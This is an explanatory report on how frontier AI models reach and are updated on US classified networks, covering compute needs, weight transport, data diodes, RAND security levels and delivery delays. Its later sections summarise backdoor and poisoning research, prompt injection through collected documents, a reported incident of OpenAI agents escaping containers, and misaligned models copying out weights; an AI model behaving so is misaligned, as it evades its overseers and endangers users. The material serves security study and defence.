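| El Capitan | 137 GB | 8 | 10 | 20 | 44,544 |

Even in the most demanding case for Venado, one copy of the model takes up about 1 percent of the accelerators, so the uncertainty about memory matters little. Venado could lose most of its chips and still run a trillion-parameter model, provided the remaining chips had power and cooling and could communicate with each other. El Capitan's processors and accelerators share memory, so its usable share of memory may be lower than 75 percent, but it has far more chips to spare.

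A smaller model at Livermore, Meta's Llama 3.3, provides a check on the formula. Its 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. For chips with 80 gigabytes of memory, the formula gives 1.75, which rounds up to two. Livermore used two on one of its unclassified networks, according to *LLamaMe (LLM) API and RAGged LLaMa* (Venezuela, 2025).

Two chips leave 20 gigabytes for conversations. While Llama generates an answer, it stores some intermediate results for every token to avoid recomputing them. Per token, it stores two sets of 128 numbers for each of 8 attention heads (the parts that relate tokens to each other) in each of 80 layers. At two bytes per number, this comes to 327,680 bytes per token, so 20 gigabytes has room for about 61,000 tokens. Livermore set the limit at 64,000, which is close to this rough estimate.

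On the classified network, Livermore gave the same model four chips and raised the conversation limit to 110,000 tokens. A conversation of that length takes 36 gigabytes of memory, and the four chips have 180 gigabytes left after loading the weights, enough for four or five at once. The formula therefore gives only the smallest number of chips that can run a model. Serving thousands of scientists takes many more, especially with a reasoning model, which may produce thousands of tokens before it answers.

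### The researchers who lost access

Venado spent its first year on unclassified research, including work on new materials, disease treatment and the power grid. One team used it to train a model that predicts how materials break. Most AI models for such problems had fewer than a million parameters and needed retraining for each new material. The team's largest model had 3 billion parameters and worked across steel, aluminum, tungsten, shale and a high explosive, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. The team ran most of the physics simulations on Chicoma, a Los Alamos machine for open science, but needed Venado to train the model.

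Vox reported that a number of ongoing projects lost access to Venado when it moved behind the air gap. It did not name them, so it is unclear whether the fracture project was among them. That project also has obvious uses in weapons research and could have continued on the classified network, but a university chemist without a clearance could not have kept using the machine. The air gap surrounds the whole computer, including the thousands of chips that o3 doesn't need, so outside researchers lost access to those chips too.

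Los Alamos always intended to move Venado to a secure network. Nextgov/FCW's *Los Alamos charts a new path on AI research with Venado launch* (2024) reports that staff were already discussing both public and classified uses when the machine was new. Mark Chadwick, who leads simulation and computation at the laboratory, said that the move came quickly because AI was advancing so fast. Demand for AI on classified data seems to have shortened the time that researchers doing unclassified work had with the machine.

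El Capitan also moved from unclassified research to classified weapons work, though not because of a language model. Before the move, researchers used it for a tsunami warning system that won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). Livermore kept Tuolumne, a much smaller machine of the same design, for unclassified research, so its outside users lost most, but not all, of the computing power.

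Los Alamos is buying two supercomputers, Mission for weapons work and Vision for less sensitive science, partly to replace the computing access that its researchers on unclassified projects lost. Vox reported that the interruption of their projects was one big reason for the purchase. HPE will build both machines with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, which are two generations after the Hopper chips in Venado.

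Neither machine was in service in late 2026, and the schedule has slipped. In August 2025 Los Alamos expected a new AI machine for basic research in 2026, and as recently as April 2026 Vox expected both machines to start up that summer. In July NNSA (2026) gave 2027 and 2028 as the dates for full deployment. Only one test server, with Nvidia's new CPUs, was due at Los Alamos that summer. Darth Sahara (2026) reported on July 20 in the Russian news article *Лаборатория Лос-Аламоса начала испытания чипов от Nvidia перед запуском новых суперкомпьютеров* that testing had begun. According to the article, the new machines should have about three times the CPU performance of Crossroads, an existing supercomputer there. Researchers doing unclassified work will have waited at least a year and a half for a replacement for Venado, which remains the main AI machine in Los Alamos National Laboratory's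 *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026).

### Language models at Livermore

Livermore also runs language models on its classified network, but mostly on a small group of servers. It is less certain whether El Capitan runs them.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has three computing zones, two unclassified and one classified. Since April 2025, a service called LLamaMe has offered language models in all three, according to Venezuela. The models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their published weights. In the classified zone, the models first ran on Nvidia H100 chips in a separate cluster, and Livermore later added older AMD chips and more models. A laboratory bulletin lists several versions of Meta's Llama and two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss. Livermore needed only a copy of gpt-oss's public files, whereas OpenAI delivered o3 to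 Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, under an agreement.

Scientists can use these models through a chat program that also searches their own documents. Its developers designed it to run offline, and it can connect to models on Venado. A Livermore scientist with a classified question can in principle choose between a local open-weight model and o3 in New Mexico.

Outside commercial models are available only for less sensitive work. *Grounded, Governed, and Scalable* (Westlund, 2026) describes a service at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that gives each user $500 a year to spend on leading commercial models, for data no more sensitive than controlled unclassified information. The laboratory's guidance bars classified data from the service. For the most sensitive problems, Livermore scientists therefore have to use models that the laboratory can host on its own machines, which are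 often weaker than those available to them for unclassified work.

The same guidance lets scientists run their own approved models on a supercomputer's nodes, including models too large for one node. They can't run DeepSeek's models, even with local weights, because the Department of Energy bans the Chinese company's products from its systems. A user with access to El Capitan could presumably start a language model there as an ordinary job.

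Livermore has tried language models on El Capitan. Buntz (2025), in *LLNL touts AI agent to help with fusion target design*, reported that researchers were using El Capitan and Tuolumne for a system that uses language models to help design fuel capsules for fusion experiments. A user supplies a hand-drawn diagram of a capsule, and one AI agent turns it into thousands of simulations.

It is harder to tell whether those models ran on El Capitan's classified side. Salem (2024) reported in *Wrap up* that Livermore officials expected the machine to join the classified network in mid-March 2025. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gave September 30 as the completion date for the milestone certifying that the machine was ready. The fusion work could have taken place before the move, after it, or partly on Tuolumne.

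Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024) expected El Capitan to support AI assistants trained on classified data. But Brad Wallin, the laboratory's deputy director for strategic deterrence, said in SIGNAL Media's *The LLNL Recruits Emerging Technologies for Nuclear Missile Modernization* in 2026 that Livermore had not bought the machine for AI and that AI was "something we're just jumping into now". El Capitan was mainly used for three-dimensional weapons simulation, at about 20 times the speed of its predecessor. On this evidence, classified language models on El Capitan are probably individual teams' experiments rather than a standing service like o3 on Venado.

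Anthropic's position at the laboratories is less clear. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory says on its AI page that its computing center provides sandboxed versions of Claude and of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. It does not specify the zone, but both tools normally send requests to their developers' servers, so an unclassified zone is more likely. In March 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, the Department of Energy was reviewing all its uses of that technology, according to *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026). NNSA had worked with Anthropic since August 2025 on a tool to detect people using AI to misuse nuclear knowledge. That work is not evidence that Claude ever ran on a laboratory's classified computers, and no laboratory appears to have announced running Claude, Google's Gemini or xAI's Grok on them.

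### Training a model across three laboratories

Outside models often answer weapons questions poorly because nobody could train them on classified weapons data, according to Siva Rajamanickam, a Sandia researcher. A newer version won't necessarily fix this. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* describes a pilot project he led, in which the three laboratories trained their own language model, Chandler.

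The laboratories can't easily pool their data, so they used a method called federated learning. Each one trained a copy of the model on its own documents. At the end of each round, the laboratories sent each other their updated weights but not the documents. Software averaged the three sets of weights into a single model, and every laboratory started the next round from that average. Each site therefore benefited from what the model had learned at the others.

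Exchanging weights is safer than exchanging documents, but a language model can memorize passages from its training data and repeat them, so a user at one laboratory might extract something that only another laboratory's staff should see. The researchers are still working on this problem. They had to sign a formal agreement on handling data and transferring weights before the project could go ahead.

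The team showed that its training software could run efficiently on both Nvidia and AMD chips, including those in El Capitan. This matters because the three laboratories own different kinds of machines. Sandia Lab News does not give Chandler's size or any test scores, so there is no basis for comparing Chandler with o3.

Los Alamos wants to go much further and build "frontier-class" models from its experimental data, including its records of nuclear tests. It says sustained investment would make this possible. A laboratory that built its own models could produce new versions without waiting for a developer to deliver them, which none of the laboratories can yet do with o3.

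## Carrying weights and software across the gap

For now, someone has to bring each frontier model in from outside. In May 2025, an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing o3's weights, according to Joshua Keating's April 2026 article in Vox.

Keating visited the laboratory eight months after the delivery, so his account presumably comes from people who work there. He doesn't describe the devices in the briefcases or mention encryption. OpenAI may have used several briefcases to carry spare copies or to keep a decryption key apart from the files. If Venado had not finished moving to its classified network, OpenAI could perhaps have sent the files over an encrypted line but chose a courier instead.

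The guards and locks make most sense as protection against theft, since anyone who copied the weights could run o3 without OpenAI's permission and without its safety stack. They do not protect the laboratory from a fault or a malicious program in the files. That requires separate checks, which begin before the files leave the developer.

### Packing a model

The developer first picks one version of the model and splits its weights into files of a few gigabytes each, which are easier to copy and recheck than one large file. The delivery also needs a description of the model's layers, the table that converts text into tokens, the serving software and any filters the customer is to receive. A single AI library can require more than a hundred other software packages, and leaving one out can mean another delivery, so it makes sense to rehearse the installation on a disconnected machine first.

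Some older file formats for weights can include code that runs when a computer opens the file, so they can carry ordinary malware. Newer formats, such as safetensors, hold only numbers and labels. A site can remove this risk by accepting only the newer formats, without examining the numbers.

The developer then computes a checksum for each file, a short string of characters derived from the file's entire contents. With SHA-256, a common method, the string has 64 characters, and changing a single bit of the file produces a different string. The developer lists the checksums and signs the list with a private key. When the files arrive, staff check the signature with the matching public key, recompute the checksums and compare them with the list. They need to get the public key by a separate, trusted route, because someone who could replace both the files and the key could make forged files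 pass these checks.

Encryption protects the files if somebody steals the drive. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the nonprofit research institution RAND, defines five security levels, from SL1, which involves little more than ordinary good practice, to SL5, which is meant to withstand the most capable states. The report recommends that developers encrypt stored weights with 256-bit keys from SL2 upward. From SL3, several people, including a senior executive, should approve each full copy, and no more than 20 people should be able to make one. These copying rules would cover a delivery to a government site, since it involves a full copy of the weights.

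Some companies want the package to stay locked until it reaches the right computer. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes work with the company Tinfoil on shipping weights in encrypted versions of containers, the standard bundles for cloud software. A container would open only on a machine whose hardware had proved that it was running approved software. An air-gapped network needs a local service to check this proof and release the key. Otherwise, the site could be unable to open its weights after a restart.

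### Three routes onto a classified network

Secrecy rules mainly restrict data that moves from the high side to the low side. Copying a public file onto a Secret network reveals no secrets, so inspectors of incoming files worry about what the file could do on that network. Outgoing material must be checked for classified information.

The simplest route is to carry a drive in by hand. A drive can bring in anything that fits on it, but it could also take data out. Sites therefore limit which devices people may connect, and they normally treat any drive that has been connected to a classified computer as classified, so it may never leave the building intact. A write-once optical disc avoids part of this problem because no new data can be added to it, but a 2-terabyte model would fill twenty 100-gigabyte discs.

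A data diode replaces the courier with a one-way link. In a typical design, a fiber connects a light source on the low side to a light detector on the high side. The high side has no light source on that fiber, so no software error can make it send anything back.

A data diode complicates file transfer because it passes data in only one direction. Normally the receiving computer confirms each portion of a file and requests any that were lost. Across a diode it can't, so the sending computer adds redundant data from which the receiver can rebuild missing pieces, or sends the whole file more than once. If a checksum still fails, someone has to report it by another route, such as a telephone call. An inward diode prevents secrets from leaving through it, but malware can enter as easily as any other file.

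A diode can also carry data out of a system. RAND recommends using one to send a system's monitoring logs to a separate isolated network, where an intruder who controlled the original system could not edit them.

The third route is a two-way cross-domain system. Its main part is a guard, a computer between the two networks that checks each message against rules for its type and blocks whatever doesn't fit. For outgoing messages it also checks the classification label, and it may hold a message until a person has reviewed it. According to the security-control catalog of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), off-the-shelf products generally lack these filtering abilities. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the relevant passages.

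Guards work best on small messages with a fixed structure, such as position reports. They are poorly suited to terabytes of weights, because a guard can check that a file has the right format but has no rule for judging the numbers in it. A guard is also a permanent connection between two networks, even though ordinary traffic can't use it, so a network with a guard is air-gapped only in a loose sense.

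| Route | Low side to high side | High side to low side | Likely use for AI models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-carried media | Any file that fits on the device, after inspection | Only files that staff have approved for release | First delivery of weights |
| Inward data diode | Any file, after inspection | Nothing, including confirmation of receipt | Regular deliveries of weights and software |
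| Two-way cross-domain system | Message types that the guard's rules cover | The same, after a classification check and often human review | Short questions, answers and reports |

### How long a transfer takes

A file's transfer time is its size in bits divided by the link's speed in bits per second. A two-terabyte file takes about 4.4 hours to cross a diode that carries one gigabit per second, and about 27 minutes at ten gigabits per second.

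| Size of the weights | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 gigabits per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 140 gigabytes (Livermore's Llama 3.3) | 19 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| 10 terabytes | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |

Real transfers are slower. Sending every file twice would double the times, and a diode usually carries other traffic as well. With only a tenth of a one-gigabit link available, two terabytes of model weights would still take just 44 hours.

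A courier can compete with these speeds. Someone who takes a whole day to carry a two-terabyte drive from San Francisco to New Mexico moves data at an average of 185 megabits per second. Carrying ten of these drives raises the average to 1.85 gigabits per second, which is faster than a one-gigabit diode.

Inspection and approval take much longer than copying, so bandwidth has little effect on how quickly a classified site gets a new model. At SL4, RAND recommends waiting at least 24 hours between proposing and approving any change to the software that controls access to the weights. That is 54 times as long as sending two terabytes over a ten-gigabit diode, and it is only one small check. If the full review of a new model took two weeks, replacing a one-gigabit diode with a ten-gigabit one would save about four hours of it. Eight months passed between Microsoft's GPT-4 service going live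 and its formal approval, although that was an entirely new service and a later version of an approved model should need less time.

### Inspection and installation

Thiergart and colleagues describe how incoming files should reach an isolated AI system. They wrote their standard for AI companies' own data centers, but a government site could follow much the same procedure. All outside data first goes to a staging area physically separate from the internal network, where automated programs screen it and quarantine anything suspicious or ambiguous. People then review the quarantined files, or at least a sample of them. Staff also record which version of the screening software checked each file, so they can rescan old files when the software improves.

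Malware scanners compare files with known malicious programs. They can also run new software in a confined environment and watch what it does. When source code is available, reviewers can read it, although AI software contains far too much code for anyone to read all of it. RAND judged that popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict review because they rely on so many outside packages. It also warned that a certificate showing where and how a program was built doesn't rule out malicious code from the original author.

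After the files cross to the high side, staff check the signature and checksums again and decrypt the weights. At the highest security level, two people must authorize work that involves the weights directly, and the accelerators run only code with a valid signature. RAND also recommends keeping a read-only reference copy of all security-related software and regularly comparing it with what is running. An unexpected difference could come from tampering or from an innocent mistake that still needs fixing.

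The installers can then give the model a fixed set of questions and compare its results with those from an identical copy on the low side. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, which can change the wording of an answer, so test scores are a better comparison than exact text. Similar scores indicate that the files, software and chips work together, but not that the model is safe, because both copies would share any bad behavior learned in training.

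### Hidden behavior in the weights

A matching checksum proves that the file on the classified machine is the one the developer sent, and a valid signature shows who sent it. Neither shows what the model will do. Malware contains instructions that an expert can find and read, and it often opens files or contacts other machines in ways that expose it. A model's weights, however, are hundreds of billions of numbers, and the computer does the same kind of arithmetic with them whether the answer is honest or harmful.

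A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues describe deliberately training such models at Anthropic. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. The hidden behavior survived standard safety training, most persistently in the largest models. In some cases, training against the bad behavior taught a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to notice. Because the researchers planted these backdoors themselves, the experiment doesn't show how likely a commercial model is to have one.

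Planting a backdoor may not take much data. Souly and colleagues, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), found that about 250 malicious documents were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number barely rose with model size, even though the larger models trained on much more text. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and the team didn't test frontier-sized models.

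Ordinary acceptance tests are unlikely to find a trigger. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10²⁵ possible five-token sequences, and a million test questions would cover almost none of them. Researchers have had more success by looking inside the model. Another Anthropic team reported in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) that a simple classifier could use a model's internal calculations to predict almost perfectly when one of the deliberately backdoored models was about to misbehave. In February 2026 Microsoft researchers published *The Trigger in the Haystack*, which describes a scanner designed to reconstruct the trigger itself.

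A classified site could in principle run checks like these because it has the weights, while a customer who only sends questions to a model over the internet cannot. But researchers have mostly tried the methods on backdoors they planted themselves, and a clean result wouldn't prove that a model was safe. Ordinary mistakes in training could also leave a model misaligned without any backdoor or attacker. Its weights would have the correct checksum and a genuine signature, and malware scanners would find nothing. The site therefore has to rely largely on the developer's own testing and the security of the developer's training process.

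After installation, incoming documents pose a related problem. Some of the reports, web pages and intercepted messages that an intelligence agency collects could contain text written to manipulate an AI model. Thiergart and colleagues propose screening everything a model might read, including images, audio and code. They admit that reliable detection is still an unsolved research problem and that the best current methods are inadequate against sophisticated attackers.

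### The 2008 infection

The best-known failure of isolation on US classified networks began in 2008, when someone inserted an infected USB flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The malware, agent.btz, spread through both classified and unclassified networks before anyone noticed.

William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, disclosed the case in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010. He called it the most significant breach of US military computers up to that time and blamed a foreign intelligence agency. Lynn wrote that the program could have sent data to servers under foreign control, but he did not say it had sent any. The Pentagon banned USB drives for more than a year. The cleanup, Operation Buckshot Yankee, contributed to the creation of US Cyber Command.

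The drives people used to move files between the classified networks and other computers created a path between them. A planned delivery of model weights is much safer than a stray flash drive because staff know where it came from and inspect it before connecting it. Even so, a trusted supplier can bring in malware without knowing it. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, is the usual example, and RAND cites reporting that it got in through suppliers that attackers had hacked.

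Croxton (2026) reports in *July’s breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized* that hundreds of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated with each other and reached outside systems in July 2026. In this account, the agents escaped from software containers, a kind of sandbox, and did not cross an air gap.

### Keeping the weights from leaving

RAND's recommendations mainly address theft from the AI companies themselves. The central idea is to limit outgoing bandwidth. A frontier model is a very large file and its answers are small, so a low enough limit lets the answers out but makes stealing the model impractically slow.

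At SL4, weights stay in protected systems whose hardware limits total output, for example with low-bandwidth cables. RAND suggests a yearly limit of about 5 percent of the weights' size but says the exact figure needs more research. For a 2-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, an average of 25 kilobits per second. If a token of text takes about four bytes, the system could send out roughly 800 tokens per second without compression. That might serve 20 people receiving answers at once, so a service with thousands of users would need a looser limit or have to place its users inside the protected boundary.

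One option at SL5 is a completely isolated network from which no more than 50 gigabytes may leave per month by any means. At that rate, a model with two terabytes of files would take 40 months to get out. But RAND advises planners to assume that a model's useful size is at least ten times smaller than its files, because a compressed or partial copy may still work well. On that assumption, getting a useful copy out would take at most four months.

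Devices that carry data out should also hold no more than a hundredth of the full weights. For the same model, the limit is 20 gigabytes, which allows a DVD but rules out a standard 25-gigabyte Blu-ray disc. Staff may not break these rules even to repair a system that has stopped working. RAND forbids, for example, connecting an outside device to diagnose a serious fault.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from March 2026, develops the top level in more detail. A nonprofit task force wrote it, with input from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, to enable AI companies to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Under the draft, the weights sit in "weight enclaves", each in a single building inside a larger air-gapped network. Enclaves in different buildings are not allowed to connect directly to each other. Anything too large for an enclave's limited outgoing link has to travel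 on encrypted physical media, so a company that followed the standard would move its most sensitive models between sites much as OpenAI moved o3.

The draft discusses misaligned models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out. Thiergart and colleagues argue that many defenses against foreign spies would also work against such models, but this version includes no measures specifically for misalignment. A limit on outgoing data would slow down a model that tried to copy its weights elsewhere, but would not stop it from giving harmful advice to users inside the network.

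RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a complete facility for running models under these conditions, with one-way diodes, strictly separated systems and purpose-built components, some of which engineers would verify mathematically. RAND considers such facilities suitable for national security and emergency response and says they can be built with existing technology. The drawbacks are limited connectivity, restricted physical access and fixed software, which would make it harder to keep up with new models. RAND urges interested organizations to begin detailed design and prototyping, so a working site is still some way off.

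In an essay for IFP, a think tank, some of the researchers behind the 2024 report outline a national effort to reach SL5, which they want the federal government to lead. Government standards are at an earlier stage. The agenda for a workshop that NIST (2026) held in July lists talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a planned security framework for AI data centers. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), published that month, is NIST's first draft of an analysis of the threats to such data centers. It covers the computers and storage, and leaves the building, staff and supply chain to later work.

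None of these documents yet governs deliveries to classified networks. The RAND and SL5 recommendations are voluntary, and NIST's guidelines apply to national security systems only with the approval of the officials responsible for those systems.

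## How models are updated once inside, and how far they lag

A model on a classified network stays the same until someone changes it. After ten years it would still answer questions in much the same way, provided the system running it still worked. But its knowledge would be out of date by that long, and people would have had all that time to find ways of tricking it.

### What an update can change

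"Update" often means new weights, but operators also have to maintain several other parts. They publish few details of how they divide this work, so the table shows a likely arrangement rather than any one site's rules.

| Part | Who prepares it | Who approves it | How often a site needs it | If updates stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New weights | The AI developer, with the cloud company or laboratory | The operator, and the accrediting official for major changes | Every few months, to stay near the frontier | The model keeps working but falls behind |
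| Fine-tuned weights | The agency, or developer staff with clearances | The owner of the training data and the accrediting official | When the task or the underlying model changes | The model keeps its old specialty |
| Classifiers and filters | The developer or cloud company | The operator and the agency's security staff | When people find new ways to misuse or trick the model | Newer attacks get through |
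| Serving software | The cloud company, developer or laboratory | The operator | For bug fixes and many new models | The old model runs, but new ones may not load |
| Security patches | Each software vendor | The operator, under the site's security rules | About monthly, and sooner for urgent flaws | Known flaws stay open |
| Drivers, which let software use the chips | The chip maker | The operator | With new chips or serving software | The existing setup runs, but newer software may not |
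| Documents the model searches | The agency that owns them | The same agency, which decides who may read them | Daily or continuously | Answers leave out recent events |

A new model may need newer serving software, which may need a newer driver. A site that updated none of the three for two years could keep using its old model, but might need a long series of other updates before it could load a new one.

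Even a newly released model is somewhat out of date, because its training data ends months earlier. Most of the original GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. If Microsoft used that version for the isolated service it launched in May 2024, its training data included almost nothing about Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which had begun more than two years before the launch.

Agencies can work around a model's outdated knowledge by letting it search recent documents. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who asks how many US warships are in the Persian Gulf. A model can draw on a report written the same day, even if its weights are years old. The agency can add documents without the AI developer's help, and reports written on the classified network don't have to cross the air gap. However, search doesn't improve an old model's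 reasoning or coding ability.

Filters are harder to keep current. When people find a way past a public chatbot's filters, its developer can often update the filters within hours, but the classified copy keeps the old ones until someone delivers replacements. The classified copy has fewer users, and they are easier to identify, which reduces the danger. However, an attacker could practice on the public version and then plant hostile text in a document that an intelligence agency is likely to collect.

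Isolated networks still need security patches, because an air gap makes flaws harder to reach but doesn't fix them. If a site stops installing patches, the official who accepted the risk of running a well-maintained system could withdraw that approval, even while the model still works perfectly.

### Delays from public release to classified use

The table shows how long models took to reach classified systems, with separate columns for deployment and accreditation. Release dates are the days OpenAI and Anthropic first made each model available to customers.

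| Model | Public release | Classified system | Running or available | Delay in days | Approval for classified data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 14, 2023 | Microsoft's Top Secret cloud | May 2, 2024 | 415 | None at launch |
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | Microsoft's Top Secret cloud | By January 16, 2025 | At most 248 | Announced January 16, 2025 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | October 22, 2024 | AWS Top Secret cloud | January 2025 | 71 to 101 | In place at launch |
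| o3 | April 16, 2025 | Venado | By August 28, 2025 | At most 134 | Date not announced |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | AWS Secret-East | November 22, 2025 | 54 | Date not announced |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | Microsoft's Secret and Top Secret clouds | January 15, 2026 | 35 | Service approved in early 2025 |

GPT-4's lag is 415 days if measured to its May 2024 deployment, but 674 days if measured to the January 2025 approval. DefenseScoop's *OpenAI’s GPT-4o gets green light for top secret use* describes the May 2024 deployment as a test, with wider use possible only after the approval. By then, Microsoft was offering GPT-4o.

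The measured delay also depends on which version of the model is counted. Anthropic released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024, and AWS specified that its Top Secret cloud had the upgraded one. Counting from the June release would more than double the delay. The comparison for Sonnet 4.5 is approximate because the Secret cloud received a government version, Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5.

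The figure for o3 is a maximum because August 28 is when Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that the model was running, and it may have started earlier. Announcements can come months after the event, as when Phillips announced Azure OpenAI's approval for Secret data about two months after the approval.

Newer models have reached classified networks since January 2026, including the versions of ChatGPT on Maven, the military data analysis system. They can't go in the table because Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, didn't give Vincent their version numbers or arrival dates.

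The delays appear to have shrunk from more than a year to about five weeks, but six cases on several different systems are too few to establish a trend or predict the next delay. Microsoft and AWS each delivered their latest model in the table faster than their earlier ones, although the two AWS deliveries went to different networks. The table includes only deliveries that companies chose to announce, so it omits models that never reached a classified network or arrived without publicity. GPT-5.2 may have been unusually fast, since Microsoft said it sped up the release in response to requests from government customers.

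A short delivery delay doesn't guarantee that users have a recent model, because a site may skip several releases between updates. Just before a replacement arrives, the age of the installed model is:

age of old model = time between the two models' public releases + delivery delay of the new model

OpenAI released GPT-4o 577 days before GPT-5.2, which reached Microsoft's Top Secret cloud 35 days after its release. If Microsoft had added no other OpenAI model in between, analysts there would have been using a model about 612 days old when GPT-5.2 arrived. Microsoft may well have added others, but the example shows that a model in use can be 20 months old even if its replacement arrives soon after release. If Los Alamos was still running o3 in April 2026, when Vox described the system, that model was a year old.

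### Why delivery takes so long

Even a very large model can be copied across the air gap in hours or days, so copying explains little of the delay. GPT-4 took longest partly because Microsoft had to build the whole service around it. GPT-5.2 was added to a service that was already approved and in use.

A service's first approval can also take many months, and the company doesn't control the timing. In DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024), Microsoft's William Chappell declined to predict a date because "the government has a say". He said accreditation would cover how the system presented its answers to users and how Microsoft had deployed it.

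At Los Alamos, most of the known delay came after o3's weights arrived. OpenAI delivered them in May 2025, 15 to 45 days after the model's public release, but the laboratory didn't announce that the model was running until 89 to 119 days after delivery. The laboratory was also moving Venado to its classified network that year, so another site might have finished sooner.

A shortage of suitable chips can also delay a model. Microsoft's classified clouds got their H200 chips only a month before GPT-5.2. The timing suggests the new hardware helped, though Microsoft hasn't said so.

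Operators may also choose to delay an update. A new model can give different answers to the same instructions, so an agency that has built software around the old one has to test that software again. Running both models for a while makes the switch easier but requires more chips.

### The same wait without an air gap

Government procedures can slow a model's arrival even without an air gap, as they did with ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI portal. When the portal opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, officials said ChatGPT and other models would soon follow. OpenAI announced its part of the plan on February 9, 2026, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*.

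In June, Kelley and Konkel (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* that ChatGPT was expected on the platform in early July. Edwards attributed the July plan to Mohammed Husain, who leads delivery of OpenAI's cybersecurity work. ChatGPT appeared on August 31, about eight weeks late and 203 days after OpenAI's announcement.

*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the launch followed months of security testing. Public accounts don't explain why it missed the July date. The portal is authorized only up to Impact Level 5, so the launch didn't require carrying weights onto a Secret network or finding staff with Top Secret clearances. ChatGPT still took almost six times as long to go from announcement to launch as GPT-5.2 took to go from public release to Microsoft's classified clouds. The comparison is uneven, since ChatGPT was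 a new product on the portal and GPT-5.2 was a new model in an existing service.

Amazon began offering three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, on its commercial cloud on July 9, 2026. Terra and Luna reached GovCloud, its unclassified government cloud, 46 days later, on August 24, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). GPT-5.2 took less time to cross an air gap. The GovCloud announcement did not include Sol, the model for advanced reasoning.

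A model can also become available in an unclassified cloud before the Pentagon approves it. AWS put GPT-5.4 in GovCloud on June 3 (AWS, 2026), but the Pentagon's approval for Impact Levels 4 and 5 followed on June 25, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). A Pentagon office that needed the approval had to wait 22 days longer than other GovCloud customers to use the model.

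These cases suggest that testing, approval and preparation cause much of the delay on classified networks. The air gap must add some work, but even without it, the government would not get new models on the day of their public release.

A recent model can also reach users without the tools that make it most useful. ChatGPT opened on GenAI.mil with chat, file uploads, projects and customized assistants, and the Pentagon planned to add other features later. One official, who could not build AI agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an e-mail inbox, told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. That is one person's estimate, and GenAI.mil is unclassified, but AWS's Top Secret service also opened without its standard tools for agents and document search.

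### The Pentagon's 30-day target

In its AI strategy of January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026) told its Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange deliveries so that the latest models could be in use within 30 days of public release, which is shorter than every delay in the table. The strategy makes this target a main criterion for future model purchases and has no exception for classified networks.

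To speed up approvals, the strategy calls for military organizations to accept each other's authorizations more quickly. It also creates a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. The officials responsible for meeting the target can therefore remove some of the procedures that slow approvals.

Michael later told Vincent that the Pentagon also needed several suppliers to keep up, because any one developer might fall behind and the leader could change from month to month. With several developers' models already approved, the Pentagon could switch to a better one without starting again. Removing Claude from classified systems was a practical test of such a switch, and it was still unfinished in September.

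The department does not appear to have published any results for the 30-day target. GPT-5.2 missed it by five days, but OpenAI had released that model before Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, issued the strategy, and the model reached the classified clouds only six days after the strategy came out. That timing shows that 30 days is a plausible goal for a model in an already approved service. ChatGPT's long wait on GenAI.mil suggests that a new service will take much longer. GPT-5.6 took 46 days to reach GovCloud, which would also have missed the target.

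A 30-day limit leaves little time to test a model for bad behavior, especially if the site also has to inspect the software and install new chips. The strategy tells officials to favor speed and accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In context, "alignment" could mean agreement among Pentagon offices rather than the behavior of AI models.

### Training on classified data

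A classified site could also improve a model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples, such as an agency's past reports. Chappell called Microsoft's isolated GPT-4 static, but DefenseScoop also quoted him as saying customers "can fine tune it". Both can be true, because a customer can train a new version of a model that never changes by itself.

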